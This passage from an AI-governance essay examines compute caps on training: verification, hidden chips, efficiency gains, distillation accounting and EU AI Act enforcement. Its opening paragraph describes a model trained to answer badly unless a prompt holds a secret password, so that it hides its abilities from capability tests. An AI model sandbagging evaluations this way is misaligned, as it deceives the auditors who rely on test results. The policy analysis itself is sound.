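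The order of events stops a developer from adapting the network to the questions. This works well against a developer who exaggerates its model's abilities, the threat Liang and colleagues have in mind. But a developer who wants its model to look narrow could train the network to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, and then produce a valid proof of a low score. The certificate would guarantee that nobody had falsified the test result, but not that the test had elicited everything the model can do.

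A proof about one training run also does not show whether the company carried out others. Shavit notes that publishing fingerprints of training transcripts would not show that a company had no undisclosed models.

### Runs that nobody declares

To rule out secret runs, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the cap falls. Data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. But a site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner is actively hiding it. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million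 would remain unaccounted for after further work.

The smallest installation they consider has 100 H100s and fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling. At the chips' peak speed, it would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps half that speed, so eight months is more realistic.

MIRI's draft would ban unmonitored clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would need at least two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could pass the 10²² threshold for approval in about a week. Between those levels, enforcement depends on people reporting their own runs or someone else discovering them.

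### How progress erodes a cap

A fixed cap becomes weaker as engineers learn to get more out of the same computation. Suppose some ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor *g* every year. It will reach 10²⁴, a hundredth of the original, after

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
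|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Scher and colleagues use the slowest rate, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The hundredfold fall could therefore take from 2.8 to 7.8 years. The study measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers gain from later training and better scaffolds.

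The two faster rates in the table are assumptions for comparison. A factor of six a year is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' interval. A factor of sixty a year would require more than two innovations a year as large as the transformer, which by their estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That pace seems unlikely to last long, but one such innovation could use up nearly two years of the expected margin with little warning.

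These estimates all concern levels of performance that some model has already reached. Nobody can measure how fast the computation needed for general intelligence is falling until someone has built it and counted the operations. Scher and colleagues add that AI methods other than deep learning might need far less computation, in which case the agreement they propose would fail.

### Distillation and computation after training

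Engineers can also move computation to where a rule does not count it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It writes 100 billion tokens of examples, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them. The student's computation depends on what the rule includes:

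| What the rule counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 6 × 10²¹ |
| The student's training and the writing of the examples | 2 × 10²³ |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 10²⁶ |

The student would be below all of MIRI's thresholds by the first count and above the threshold for a ban by the last. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include the computation used to generate synthetic data. *Keep the Future Human* also adds the teacher's training, and counts a fine-tuned model together with the model it started from. By that method, the total for a customs model built on a published language model includes all of the published model's computation. This rule suits a guarantee best, because the published model's abilities carry over too, but it is also the hardest to apply. The freight company may not know how much computation its supplier used, or which other models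 generated some of the supplier's data.

Computation while the model is in use is even harder to control, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether to count it. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but its limits on training do not cover methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting and the better harnesses that made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second covers models in use, but it is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, so it would stop very few users.

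### Lowering the limit

Supporters of caps answer much of this by saying that the limit can change. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency. After 30 days the change would need approval from an executive council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. *Keep the Future Human* would also let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms.

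To keep up with a threefold gain each year, the agency would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years. The smallest cluster that needs watching would also shrink, from MIRI's 16 chips to one chip after two and a half years, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore want to slow progress by restricting AI research, and would limit larger runs to methods on an approved list. They regret this proposal but consider it necessary, and if a cap is to last for decades they are probably right. But it would extend the limit from machines to what thousands of researchers may work on. Lowering a cap also does nothing about models that already exist, since people can secretly copy a published network.

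Combining a cap on computation with other triggers is more promising. MIRI's inspectors could pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities, and would use models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to watch for unexpected progress. Aguirre's lower tiers depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence, regardless of how much computation is used. These additions make a cap much safer by bringing back tests of what a model can do, but it is difficult to show with such tests that a model cannot do something.

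### What auditors can now demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, including records of the computation used in training, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

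None of this requires a guarantee that a model is not general. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but that is a claim about danger rather than generality. Generality matters at the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. If the customs model wrote text and had taken more compute than that to train, the freight company could argue that it was too narrow to count as general-purpose. If the argument succeeded, the company would avoid some paperwork. The law does not require it to prove that no prompt or scaffold could make the model general.

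In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Both companies are trying to build general systems, so their evaluators would not be checking claims that a system lacks general intelligence.

Aguirre's proposals come closest to requiring one. *Keep the Future Human* would make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI liable for any harm it does, even if they were not negligent. A developer could avoid this liability by preparing a safety case that its system is narrow, meaning it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and getting an agency or accredited auditor to approve it. Models at least ten times below the caps could also qualify for an exemption, for which the developer would only have to supply credible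 estimates of training computation and running speed. The freight company, whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, could claim that exemption with those two estimates, without showing what its model can or cannot do.
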